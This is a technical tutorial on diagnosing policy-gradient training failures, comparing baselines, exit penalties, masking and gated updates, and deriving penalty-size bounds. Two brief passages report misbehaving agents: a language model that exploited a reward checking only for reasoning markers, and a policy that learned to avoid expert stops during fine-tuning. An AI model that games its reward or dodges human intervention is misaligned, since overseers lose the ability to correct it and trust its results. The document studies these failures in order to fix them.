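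*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example from a teaching tool. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and can reach a goal worth +10 in the opposite corner in eight steps. Two pits also end the episode, and the nearer one is four steps away. Each step that doesn't end the episode gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each move in each cell. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but 30 percent of the time it picks a move at random.

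Students can edit the rewards. When the pits were worth +5, the agent learned to go to a pit in all 10 seeds. This was an exploration failure. The pits were closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely or never got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Value iteration still chose the goal, because at the start the goal is worth 6.38 and a pit is worth only 5 × 0.95³ minus the step costs, or about 4.0. Jueng reports mistakenly blaming the reward at first.

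When the pits were worth +20, the agent also went to a pit in all 10 seeds, but this time value iteration showed that doing so was the best policy, with a value of 16.86 from the start state. The agent had therefore learned correctly. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Because the agent behaves the same way at +5 and +20, the two cases can only be told apart by comparing its behaviour with the best policy.

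The lab also shows why a successful penalty doesn't identify the cause of the failure. With the default pit reward of −10, the same algorithm learns the route to the goal, so a penalty fixes this exploration failure too, even though Q-learning has no committal updates. A direct test for an exploration failure is to count how often the agent reached the best outcome during training. If it almost never did, the next step is to start some episodes close to the goal and see whether it learns from there.

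Most real problems are too large for value iteration. A rough substitute is to write a simple script that behaves as intended and score it with the training reward. If the script scores higher than the trained agent, the reward isn't the obstacle. If the agent scores higher while doing the wrong thing, the reward may favour the bad behaviour, though a clumsy script could also explain the gap.

### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

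A reward that omits a requirement can have the same effect as one that gives the wrong number. *R²PO* (2026) describes a language model that had to mark off its reasoning and its answer. The training reward checked only that the marks were present, while the final evaluation required exactly one set. Late in training, the model began producing redundant reasoning blocks, which did not lower its training reward but failed the evaluation.

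The usual sign is a high training reward with a low rate of success at the real task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses a simple rule that raises a warning if the average reward, including shaping terms, is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. The rule gives false alarms in some environments, so a warning is only a reason to run the comparison in check 6. An agent that can collect reward indefinitely by idling is another case of this kind, and a baseline won't fix it.

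### When the signal disappears

An agent can also stall because its samples no longer contain any information. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied this in a simulated advertising auction. In each of five rounds, the agent bid against a competitor who always bid 5. Bids below 5 lost, and bids above 5 won but cost more the higher they were, so the best bids were just above the losing ones. An agent that lost every round had a return of zero.

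In plain REINFORCE, a return of zero doesn't change the policy. If an update pushes nearly all the bids below 5, later batches are almost all zeros, and the policy stays where it is. This should be easy to tell apart from committal updates in the logs, because the weights are exactly zero rather than positive.

Kumar and colleagues started the bids at an average of 10, safely above the threshold, and ran three seeds at each learning rate for 500 epochs of 50 episodes. The results at fixed learning rates were poor:

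| Method | Learning rate | Result in three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | All improved briefly, then collapsed early |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at a low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | None reached a useful reward |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | All learned slowly, with no collapse during the run |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | All improved substantially, then collapsed late |
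| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | All collapsed early |

An actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and uses its predictions to update the policy. Because runs can collapse late, early progress doesn't show that a run will succeed. Kumar and colleagues called a collapse late if the reward was still at least 5, out of a possible 25, after the first fifth of training.

Three remedies other than a baseline helped. The first limited how far each update could move the network's weights by dividing the step size by the length of the gradient, so that a sudden large gradient couldn't push the policy across the threshold. With this change, all nine REINFORCE runs without a baseline kept a high reward for 1,000 epochs.

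The second was to replace the policy network's ReLU output function with the smooth function softplus. ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input, while softplus approaches zero gradually. At fixed learning rates, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs with softplus and no baseline kept a high reward, compared with none of the nine with ReLU.

The third was to choose a better starting point. With ordinary random initialization, all nine REINFORCE runs without a baseline earned zero throughout. Starting the bids above the threshold gave the agent something to learn from, but it didn't prevent a later collapse, as the table shows. A learned baseline steadied some runs but couldn't restore the signal once it was gone.

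These remedies were less reliable for the actor-critic method. Five of nine runs collapsed even with limited steps and smooth outputs together. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic in a repeat of one fixed-rate run, near the point of collapse. With two rounds left, bidding just below 5 was actually worth about 10 and bidding just above it about 15. The critic's predictions implied about 0 and −5, so its errors pushed the policy toward losing bids. Smaller steps only slow that down. You can check a critic by running the current policy many times from each of a few states and comparing the average return with the prediction.

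The study used one small environment and three seeds per setting, so its failure rates won't apply to other tasks, but the check for exact zeros applies to any task.

### When every sample in a group gets the same reward

GRPO can lose its signal even when the rewards are high. It gives each answer in a group the weight

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer gets the same reward, the numerator is zero for all of them, whether they were all correct or all wrong. An exit penalty that every answer in the group receives also cancels out.

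Identical rewards within a group are common when a task is too easy or too hard. With groups of eight and a reward of 1 or 0, a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time gets identical rewards in less than 1 percent of groups. This rises to 66 percent of groups at a success rate of 5 percent, and to 92 percent at a success rate of 1 percent.

Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs in software repositories, with a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model almost never succeeded, so nearly every group contained only zeros. Within 30 steps, the entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the outputs shrank to about four tokens, far too short to fix a bug.

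Groups with identical rewards can't have caused that drop by themselves, because they don't move the policy. The run also had no penalty for drifting from the original model and no entropy bonus, so the few groups with mixed rewards presumably caused almost all of the change. Verma likewise blames a combination of rare successes, an all-or-nothing reward and update limits that didn't counteract falling entropy, but one run isn't enough to separate these causes.

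Verma stabilized training over five further versions by adjusting the update limits, the learning rate and the reward, among other things. Partial rewards for activity, such as running commands and producing edits, made rewards differ between attempts in the same group. This gave the model something to learn, but it did not teach the model to fix bugs. The last version ran for 146 steps without collapsing, but only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the average reward was slightly lower than near the start.

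You can check for this failure by logging the share of groups with identical rewards, split into all right and all wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that this share was between 28 and 45 percent in mathematics training with ordinary GRPO. Across 245 configurations, the share early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy, probably in part because harder problems lead to both more groups with identical rewards and lower accuracy. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) found that the share can also start near zero and grow during training, so one early measurement isn't enough.

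A high share of steps with zero reward and zero loss doesn't always mean that a run has failed. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because 70 percent of its steps were like this, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all weights are positive, even for leaving, and seeds settle on different actions | Committal updates | Subtract a constant from the return and rerun the same seeds |
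| Leaving has negative weights, but idling crowds out finishing in every seed | A mediocre action that is much more common than the best one | Start with a higher probability of finishing |
| Reward was good, then fell to zero, and the weights are now exactly zero | Loss of signal | Restart from before the drop with a limit on update size |
| Reward falls although the updates are small and not zero | A critic with wrong predictions | Compare its predictions with measured returns |
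| The best outcome almost never appears in the logs | Exploration failure | Start some episodes close to the goal |
| Most groups have identical rewards | No relative signal | Separate all-right from all-wrong groups and change the difficulty |
| Training reward is high but task success is low | A reward that favours the wrong behaviour | Score the best known policy with the same reward |
| Actions with negative weights become extremely rare during repeated updates on old data | Too much suppression | Rerun with fresh samples for each update |
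| Entropy is low but the held-out score is rising | Normal improvement | Keep training and watch the held-out score |

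## Choosing between a baseline and an exit penalty

A baseline and an exit penalty can both make the agent less likely to repeat a bad action, but a baseline applies to every action, while an exit penalty applies only to leaving.

### The same bad draw under each repair

In the three-action example, the actions start with equal probabilities and the step size is 0.5. If the agent's first draw is to leave, the original reward of 0.2 raises the probability of leaving from 0.333 to 0.356.

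With an exit penalty that makes the reward −1, the score for leaving changes by 0.5 × 2/3 × (−1) = −0.333, and each of the other two scores rises by 0.5 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.167. The score for leaving is then 0.5 below the other two, so the probability of leaving is e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + 2), or about 0.233.

With a baseline of 0.6 and no penalty, the learning rule uses 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The score for leaving falls by 0.133 and the others rise by 0.067. This lowers the probability of leaving to about 0.290. The penalty has a bigger effect here only because −1 is farther from zero than −0.4.

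The other two draws make the difference between the repairs clearer. Each entry is the probability of the action that the agent has just taken, which was 0.333 before the draw:

| Repair | After finishing | After idling | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.403 | 0.356 |
| Penalty only | 0.452 | 0.403 | 0.233 |
| Baseline of 0.6 only | 0.379 | 0.333 | 0.290 |
| Penalty, with the policy's average reward as baseline | 0.427 | 0.379 | 0.215 |

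When the probability of leaving falls, the other two actions gain what it loses, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If those two actions are equally likely, each gains half. Otherwise the more likely one gains much more, because the update raises each action's score in proportion to its probability, and the softmax formula then multiplies that probability by the exponential of the rise.

Suppose the agent finishes 5 percent of the time, idles 85 percent and exits 10 percent. After one exit with a reward of −1, exiting falls to 4.5 percent and idling rises to 91.9 percent. Finishing also drops, to 3.6 percent, although the agent has seen no evidence against finishing. A baseline of 0.6 lowers finishing too, but only to 4.4 percent.

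### What a penalty leaves unrepaired

Without a baseline, idling still becomes more likely every time the agent idles. The penalty makes no difference to that update.

The penalty also affects fewer batches as the agent learns not to exit. If the agent exits in 1 percent of episodes, about 60 percent of 50-episode batches contain no exits. Every reward in those batches is positive, as it was before the penalty was added.

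The same limit applies to lock-in under natural policy gradient. A reward of −1 for leaving doesn't help in the roughly one run in 20 where the agent idles in every episode, because the agent never receives the penalty. It removes only the much smaller chance that the agent leaves in every episode.

Using a baseline with the penalty helps, but the two interact. At the start of the example, the policy's average reward without the penalty is 0.6, the same as the reward for idling. If that average is the baseline, an idle draw changes nothing. The penalty lowers the average to 0.2, so idling is now better than average and an idle draw raises the probability of idling to 0.379.

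### How a penalty can favour idling

The same interaction affects exact updates. Take the policy that finishes 5 percent of the time, idles 85 percent and leaves 10 percent:

| | Reward of 0.2 for leaving | Reward of −1 for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Advantage of finishing | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Advantage of idling | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Rate of change of the probability of finishing | about +0.0005 | about −0.003 |

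The rates are per unit of step size. Both advantages rise by 0.12, but the increase boosts idling 17 times as much because idling is 17 times as common. Finishing was slowly becoming more likely without the penalty, but adding the penalty makes it less likely at first.

At a step size of 0.5, the probability of finishing falls to about 3.7 percent before recovering. It reaches 50 percent after around 160 exact updates, compared with around 90 without the penalty.

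Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the general pattern. When a policy has nearly settled on a mediocre action, the actions worse than it pull the average reward down, and this gives the mediocre action a positive advantage. With three actions, the score for the best action grows faster than the score for the mediocre one only if

π(finish) / π(leave) ≥ (r(idle) − r(leave)) / (2 · (r(finish) − r(idle)))

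With the original rewards, the right-hand side is 0.5, so finishing must be at least half as common as leaving. With a reward of −1 for leaving, the right-hand side is 2, and a larger penalty would raise it further. The penalty also makes leaving disappear faster, so the ratio on the left grows faster, which is why the agent in the example recovers.

This problem would not arise if the agent couldn't leave. Starting from the same odds of finishing to idling, its probability of finishing would reach 50 percent in just under 60 updates. Action masking can prevent the agent from leaving by setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent samples an action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew. Agents trained with a negative reward for invalid actions scaled badly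 and sometimes struggled to find even the first reward.

The effect of a penalty can also spread to situations where it doesn't belong. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that are invalid in some states and valid in others. A neural network that learns to avoid such an action in the states it has visited also avoids it in states it hasn't visited, because the same weights score the action in both. An entropy bonus protects the valid actions but slows learning. Masking avoids that trade-off, but it requires the program to know before each action whether the action is allowed, which is often impossible, for instance when a robot might slip.

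### Why a value baseline prevents lock-in

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examines natural policy gradient with a value baseline, which is the policy's exact average reward. With this baseline and a suitable step size, the method converges to the best action with probability 1 instead of sometimes settling permanently on a wrong one, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

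The baseline shrinks the update as the policy settles. Suppose the agent idles 99 percent of the time and leaves 1 percent. Its average reward is 0.596, so each time it idles, the update is weighted by 0.004 instead of the 0.6 it would get without a baseline. If the agent keeps idling, the score for idling grows only logarithmically, and the total probability of the other actions shrinks no faster than about 1/t. The baseline therefore cuts the committal rate from infinity to 1, the same rate as for plain REINFORCE.

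If finishing then becomes more common than leaving, the average rises above 0.6 and idle draws start to make idling less likely. With a reward of −1 for leaving, this happens only once finishing is four times as common as leaving.

When each action's reward is fixed, no single update with a value baseline can lower the expected reward, because each update makes the sampled action more likely if it is better than average and less likely if it is worse.

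Lower variance can't explain the result. If the agent idles 99.98 percent of the time and takes each of the other actions 0.01 percent of the time, the average squared size of the gradient estimate is about 10,400 without a baseline and about 3,200 with one. Both figures grow without limit as the rare actions become rarer, but only the version with the baseline is certain to converge. This agrees with experiments by Chung and colleagues, in which equally noisy baselines gave opposite results.

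The guarantee doesn't rule out a very long stall. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95. The policy started with 88 percent of its probability on the second best action, and the average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before the policy shifted toward the best one.

The proof also requires the true average reward, which a real agent has to estimate. When rewards are noisy, the step size has to shrink during training. The paper leaves learned baselines as an open question. Mei and colleagues proved that plain REINFORCE converges without a baseline, so the practical question is how long the agent stays stuck.

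### A learned baseline in the auction experiments

Kumar and colleagues also tested a learned baseline in their simulated auction. They ran REINFORCE with and without it, using three seeds per setting:

| Setting | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU outputs, three fixed learning rates | No run kept a high reward | The same outcome for every seed |
| Softplus outputs, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | High reward, with repeated sharp drops | High reward, with far fewer drops |
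| Softplus outputs, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | Two runs collapsed and one never learned | Two runs never learned and one failed numerically |
| ReLU outputs, limited update size | All nine runs kept a high reward | All nine runs kept a high reward |

The baseline clearly helped in only one of these settings. At that learning rate, the agent still won some auctions, and a positive baseline gave each losing episode a negative weight instead of the zero weight it would have under plain REINFORCE. Each time the agent made a losing bid, the update made that bid less likely.

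Once the agent loses every episode, there are no better outcomes to compare the losses with. A learned baseline can still produce nonzero updates, but they don't consistently raise the bids again. A fixed penalty for losing every round would have much the same limit, because if every episode in a batch has a return of −1, the penalty acts as a constant and the updates average to zero.

Limiting the size of each update helped more than the baseline in these experiments. A later set of runs combined limited updates with softplus outputs. In that set, one run with a baseline learned too slowly to reach a high reward, while all three runs without a baseline reached one. With three seeds, that difference could easily be chance.

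### When a baseline isn't enough

Subtracting a baseline from every reward can't change which action is best. If leaving earned 0.8, the agent would learn to prefer leaving to idling, whatever the baseline. If leaving earned 1.2, the agent would learn to leave every time. The designer then has to change the reward itself, and an exit penalty is the simplest way to do so.

A penalty can also protect against a bad estimate of the baseline. Early in training, a critic may predict a value of zero everywhere. The weight on leaving is then 0.2 − 0 = +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to leave again. Changing the exit reward to −1 makes the weight negative from the first exit. This works only if the exit reward is below the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted −2, an exit with a reward of −1 would still get a weight of −1 − (−2) = +1.

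In longer tasks, ending the episode on exit can already act as a penalty, because the agent loses all the rewards it would have collected later. When it does, the agent doesn't need a further penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a policy during fine-tuning. Each stop ended the episode, and the reward for interventions was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and this made its success rate collapse. The paper's solution was to have the critic keep counting the value of the next state after a stop.

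The effect of ending an episode early depends on whether the later rewards are positive. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) studied a simulated pendulum whose episodes ended if it tilted too far. This rule removed misleading local optima when the agent maximised positive rewards, but when the agent minimised costs, it created a new one, in which the agent tipped the pendulum over early to avoid further costs. A penalty on the final step can fix this, and so can a bonus on every earlier step.

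There can be a good reason to keep every reward positive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies a robot's reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that rises when the robot violates a constraint. This also shrinks any penalties in the reward. If δ is 0.8, an energy penalty of 0.5 becomes 0.1, so the robot loses less reward for wasting energy when it violates a constraint. The paper therefore replaces penalties with bounded positive rewards for the desired behaviour. The learning rule still needs a baseline, because every return is positive.

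### Comparisons with and without a penalty

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of an exit penalty. Doing so would require training an agent many times with and without the penalty, with otherwise only positive rewards, no baseline, and no other changes. Each existing comparison differs from this in an important way.

The closest comes from language models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO and a critic. Their method stops an answer early when the model has been choosing tokens it considers unlikely and the critic predicts a low return, and it gives the stopped answer a reward of −1. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, they measured these scores:

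| Training method | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 40.1 |
| Ordinary PPO, no early stopping | 45.3 |
| Early stopping with the penalty | 46.3 |
| Early stopping without the penalty | 43.7 |
| Random stopping at the same rate | 42.4 |

The penalty added 2.6 points, and without it, early stopping did worse than ordinary PPO. But the model improved in every version, so there was no collapse for the penalty to prevent. Because all the versions had a critic, the weights could be negative even without a penalty. The poor result for random stopping suggests that it matters a lot which answers the method cuts off.

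Outside language models, the results are mixed. In *GridToPix* (2021), agents that had to move furniture together needed much more training experience after the researchers dropped a penalty for failed actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) added a termination penalty and a cost penalty together. The average score rose from 1.4 to 2.4 in a small version of the game Seaquest but fell from 8.2 to 2.3 in Breakout.

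*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compared penalties on a task where several agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. Over 30 runs of PPO per method, agents with a large penalty for failure did worst, taking about 106 steps on average, compared with 28 for agents with no penalty and 18 for agents with a Lagrangian penalty, which did best. The agents were minimising costs, so positive rewards can't have caused the poor result with the large penalty.

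Other studies are even harder to interpret. *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Pula, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of about 4 percent in success rate on robot manipulation tasks, but it introduced penalties together with a method that learns from both the start and the end of a task. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) varies only the penalty for violating a constraint, from 0 to 1, to see how penalties affect control performance and safety. It found that larger penalties made the control inputs change more slowly.

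The argument that an exit penalty prevents collapse rests mainly on the arithmetic of the update. The argument for a baseline is stronger because it rests on proofs and on experiments that vary only the baseline.

### Other ways to free a stuck policy

Some learning rules help a policy escape from a poor action without any change to the reward. Delightful Policy Gradient, which Osband (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, multiplies each update by a gate between 0 and 1:

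gate = σ(advantage × −log π(a))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns large negative numbers into values near 0 and large positive ones into values near 1. A rare action keeps nearly all of its update if it turns out well and almost none if it turns out badly. Osband reasons that the policy already avoids rare, bad actions, so lowering their probability further does little good and can distort the update.

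Suppose leaving has a reward of −1, and take the policy that finishes 5 percent of the time, idles 85 percent and leaves 10 percent. The gates are about 0.83 for finishing, 0.51 for idling and 0.03 for leaving. With these gates, the probability of finishing rises by about 0.0012 times the step size, whereas the ordinary exact update would lower it by 0.003 times the step size.

Mei and Osband tested the method on image classifiers that they had first trained to give the same wrong digit for every picture. Longer training on the wrong digit left ordinary policy gradient with more errors after 10,000 steps of recovery, but made almost no difference to the gated version.

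The gate can also suppress a penalty that the agent needs. Mei and Osband construct a task with two equally likely situations, in which the same action earns +10 in one and −100 in the other, and refusing earns 0. A single parameter sets the probability of the action in both, so the best policy is never to take it. Ordinary policy gradient learns this. The gated version suppresses the rare −100 and settles on taking the action about 12 percent of the time, losing about 5 per episode on average. A designer who relies on a large exit penalty should be careful about combining it with this gate.

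*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) changes the update in another way, by adding η · (R − b) to the sampled action's score only. If b is the exact average reward, the average update is the same as before. But the individual updates no longer shrink as the policy settles on an action, so noise in the rewards can move the policy away from that action.

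One test used three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and started with more than 99.9 percent of the probability on an action with an average reward of 0. With noisy rewards, the ordinary update produced no learning in 1,000 steps, while the new update led to good behaviour. Both updates failed when the rewards had no noise.

A baseline that is too high helps this estimator, because every draw then makes the sampled action less likely and the policy spreads out. With a fixed baseline of 1.4 in the three-action example, the average update would pull the policy toward finishing 55 percent of the time, idling 27 percent and leaving 18 percent. As the baseline estimate improves, the policy can then settle on finishing. A baseline that is too low has the opposite effect. In another test with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, starting the baseline at −4 made this estimator worse than the ordinary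 one, even when the policy started with equal probabilities.

Garg and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, a common remedy that rewards the agent for keeping its policy varied. In two control tasks where they swapped the left and right actions halfway through, the bonus didn't seem to help the ordinary estimator recover.

### Which to try first

1. If the program can tell in advance which actions leave the region, mask them. The agent can still settle on idling, so continue with step 2.
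2. If nearly all the weights in the training logs are positive, subtract a baseline inside the learning rule and rerun the same seeds. An estimate of the average return from the current state is a good default. This step doesn't apply to GRPO.
3. If the reward as written makes leaving at least as good as staying, add an exit penalty and keep the baseline.
4. If leaving earns less than staying but still gets positive weights after step 2, check the critic against measured returns. A penalty can hold the agent inside the region while you repair the critic.
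5. If leaving already has negative weights and the agent is settling on idling, don't add a penalty. Start training from a policy that finishes more often, or try a gated update.
6. If the weights are exactly zero, go back to a checkpoint from before the drop and limit the size of the updates. Neither a baseline nor a penalty is likely to bring the signal back.
7. After adding a penalty, log how often the agent finishes and how often it idles, as well as how often it leaves. If exits fall but idling gains at the expense of finishing for more than a short time, reduce the penalty.

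## Setting the size of the penalty

The penalty needed for the best policy to stay inside can differ in size from the penalty needed to make the update after an exit negative. In the three-action example, any exit reward below 0.6 makes leaving worse than idling, so the original 0.2 is already low enough. But REINFORCE without a baseline discourages leaving after each exit only if the exit reward is below zero.

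In longer tasks, an agent can keep collecting rewards for a while after a fatal mistake before it leaves the region. Discounting over that delay reduces the penalty's effect, so the penalty has to be larger.

### A bound based on the delay

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty that is always large enough when actions have predictable results. The paper illustrates the problem with a car driving toward a pedestrian, where a collision becomes unavoidable once the car is going too fast to stop in time.

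Let H be the largest possible number of steps from the fatal action to the failure, counting the fatal action itself. If the action takes the agent straight out of the region, H is 1. Every normal reward lies between r_min and r_max, and after a failure the agent receives −C on every step forever. The proof compares the best possible result of a fatal action with the worst possible result of a safe one:

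- After a fatal action, the agent gets at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and get at least r_min on every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ).

The safe action is better if its worst result beats the fatal action's best result. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

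Most training programs end the episode at a failure, so they can't keep applying the penalty C at each step. A single penalty of C / (1 − γ) has the same discounted value, and Thomas and colleagues use this form in their algorithm.

For rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 10 steps, the bound is about 0.106 per step, or 10.6 as a one-off penalty. These are the one-off penalties for other delays and discount factors:

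| Longest delay H | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 steps | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 steps | about 376,000 | 173 | 105 |

When γ is close to 1, the required penalty is close to H, because the agent can gain at most 1 per step before it fails. When γ is 0.9, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later is discounted to less than 1/37,000 of its size, so it has to be very large to have any effect.

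The bound assumes the worst case on both sides, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

### What changes when every reward is positive

When every reward is positive, ending the episode on exit already acts as a penalty. Setting C to zero in the bound shows that this is enough to keep the best policy inside if

r_min > (1 − γ^H) · r_max

If γ = 0.99 and an agent that stays inside keeps earning rewards indefinitely, r_min only has to be more than 1 percent of r_max when the exit is immediate. The threshold rises to 9.6 percent with a delay of 10 steps and 63 percent with a delay of 100 steps. *MOPA* uses a similar idea for safe learning, defining a problem with early termination that has the same optimal value function as the original problem with a safety constraint.

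The penalty must be much larger when step rewards are negative. If they range from −1 to 0 and γ = 0.99, the bound on a one-off penalty for an immediate exit is 101.

A penalty may be necessary for learning even when the best policy would avoid fatal actions without one. Suppose rewards range from 0.6 to 1, γ is 0.99 and a fatal action ends the episode after a delay of 10 steps. The return is at least 60 for staying inside and at most 9.6 for a fatal action, so staying inside maximises the objective. But REINFORCE without a baseline still makes the fatal action more likely each time the agent takes it, because the return is positive.

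To make that update negative, a one-off penalty P has to outweigh the rewards collected before the failure:

P > r_max · (1/γ^H − 1) / (1 − γ)

This is the one-off bound from Thomas and colleagues with r_min set to zero. In this example it comes to 10.6, although the objective needs no penalty. So if every reward is positive and there is no baseline, the penalty calculation should use zero for r_min. When γ is 1, the bound is H times r_max.

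With an accurate baseline, the update is already negative without a penalty, because the baseline here would be at least 60, and 9.6 minus 60 is well below zero.

### Alive bonuses

Many simulated walking tasks give the robot a constant reward, called an alive bonus, for every step on which it hasn't fallen. A bonus of b per step raises r_min and r_max by b, which lowers the required C by b. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step therefore has the same effect on the best policy as a one-off penalty of 100.

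An alive bonus and an exit penalty have opposite effects on REINFORCE without a baseline. The bonus raises every return, including the return after a fatal action when the fall comes several steps later. The penalty lowers the return after a fatal action and can make it negative. Replacing an exit penalty with an alive bonus can therefore leave the best policy unchanged but make committal updates worse.

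Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from three simulated robots, a hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, so that the reward would not already encourage them to stay upright. They also tested a running robot whose head must not touch the ground. Their agent learned a model of its surroundings and used it to predict the next 10 steps, so it could encounter the penalty in those predictions before it actually failed. After each episode, the program recalculated the penalty C from the lowest and highest rewards so far.

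Over five seeds per method, the agent achieved returns similar to or better than those of several model-free safety methods, with far fewer failures. With C set to zero, the same kind of agent also learned quickly but failed more often. In a separate test with fixed values of C, larger penalties substantially reduced failures but slowed the growth in reward. All these agents used a critic, so the experiments show how a penalty affects safety but don't test whether it prevents collapse from committal updates.

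### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, asked when a penalised problem has the same solution as one that forbids failure. Their answer uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car that can't stop in time is outside the kernel, even though it may still be in the permitted region because it hasn't hit anything yet.

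They proved that if every state outside the kernel leads to failure within a fixed time, some finite penalty is large enough. Above that threshold, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. In discrete time, their threshold is

p* = [r_doomed · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_exit − r_stay) / γ − V_worst] / γ^T

- T is the longest time from entering a doomed state (one outside the kernel) to failure.
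- r_doomed is the highest reward in a doomed state.
- r_exit is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel.
- r_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent in the kernel.
- V_worst is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any state in the kernel.

Dividing by γ^T makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure. Using V_worst can give a much smaller threshold than the bound from Thomas and colleagues, which assumes that a safe agent might earn only r_min forever. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 9, the threshold is about 11.6 when V_worst is zero. It drops to about 0.6 if the agent can earn a return of at least 10 from every state in the kernel.

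In one example, a robot receives −1 per second while it drives along a shelf and +1 per second while it falls. The negative reward stops when it reaches the far end, which takes at most five seconds. For an agent that looks about one second ahead, the minimum penalty for hitting the floor is 4.4 if the fall takes one second and about 295 if it takes five.

Looking further ahead lowers the minimum penalty only up to a point. With a one-second fall, the minimum rises again when the agent looks much further ahead, because it then gives more weight to the reward it loses by driving to the far end.

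The choice of ordinary rewards matters just as much. In a simulated satellite with a discount factor of 0.6, Massiani and colleagues defined failure as crashing or drifting out of radio range. They compared three reward schemes:

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit with no radial motion, 0 elsewhere | Any penalty above zero |
| 1 anywhere near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
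| −1 at high speed, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

Under the second scheme, a satellite can earn reward as it passes the target distance, even when it is moving too fast to avoid failure, so the penalty has to outweigh that reward. Under the third scheme, some safe states have low values because staying safe reduces the satellite's reward. Checking whether the agent earns positive rewards in states where failure is already unavoidable is useful before choosing a large penalty.

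The formula also gives a reason to penalise the earliest reliable sign of failure. Suppose a robot always falls within 100 steps of losing its balance, and a sensor can detect after 10 steps that the fall is unavoidable. Applying the penalty and ending the episode at that point reduces the bound for a one-off penalty from 173 to 10.6 at γ = 0.99. This works only if the sensor doesn't also go off when the robot can still recover.

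These results assume that the agent can't earn more reward after it fails. If it can, the penalty must also outweigh the reward it earns later. In the humanoid experiment by Wan and colleagues, for example, the penalty for each reset would have had to be about 120 instead of 10 for the policy with few resets to score higher.

### Why a huge penalty is risky in practice

Raising the penalty beyond the threshold doesn't change the return of an optimal policy that starts in the viability kernel, because that policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty. An agent that is still learning does fail, however, and the penalty for each failure affects its updates.

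The earlier policy finishes 5 percent of the time, idles 85 percent and leaves 10 percent. One exit with a reward of −1 cut its probability of finishing to 3.6 percent. A reward of −10 would cut that probability to 0.1 percent and raise idling to 99.9 percent. Even with exact updates, the policy would then need more than 2,000 steps to reach a 50 percent chance of finishing.

A large penalty can also discourage good actions that the agent took long before its mistake. Suppose the agent earns 1 on each step and makes the mistake 50 steps after a good action, with γ = 0.99. With a penalty of 10.6, the return from that action is about +33, so REINFORCE makes the action more likely, but a penalty of 173 lowers the return to about −65, so REINFORCE makes it less likely.

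Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the best practical choice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. They warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, in which a large negative value for a doomed state can lower the estimated values of nearby safe states.

### When some risk is unavoidable or allowed

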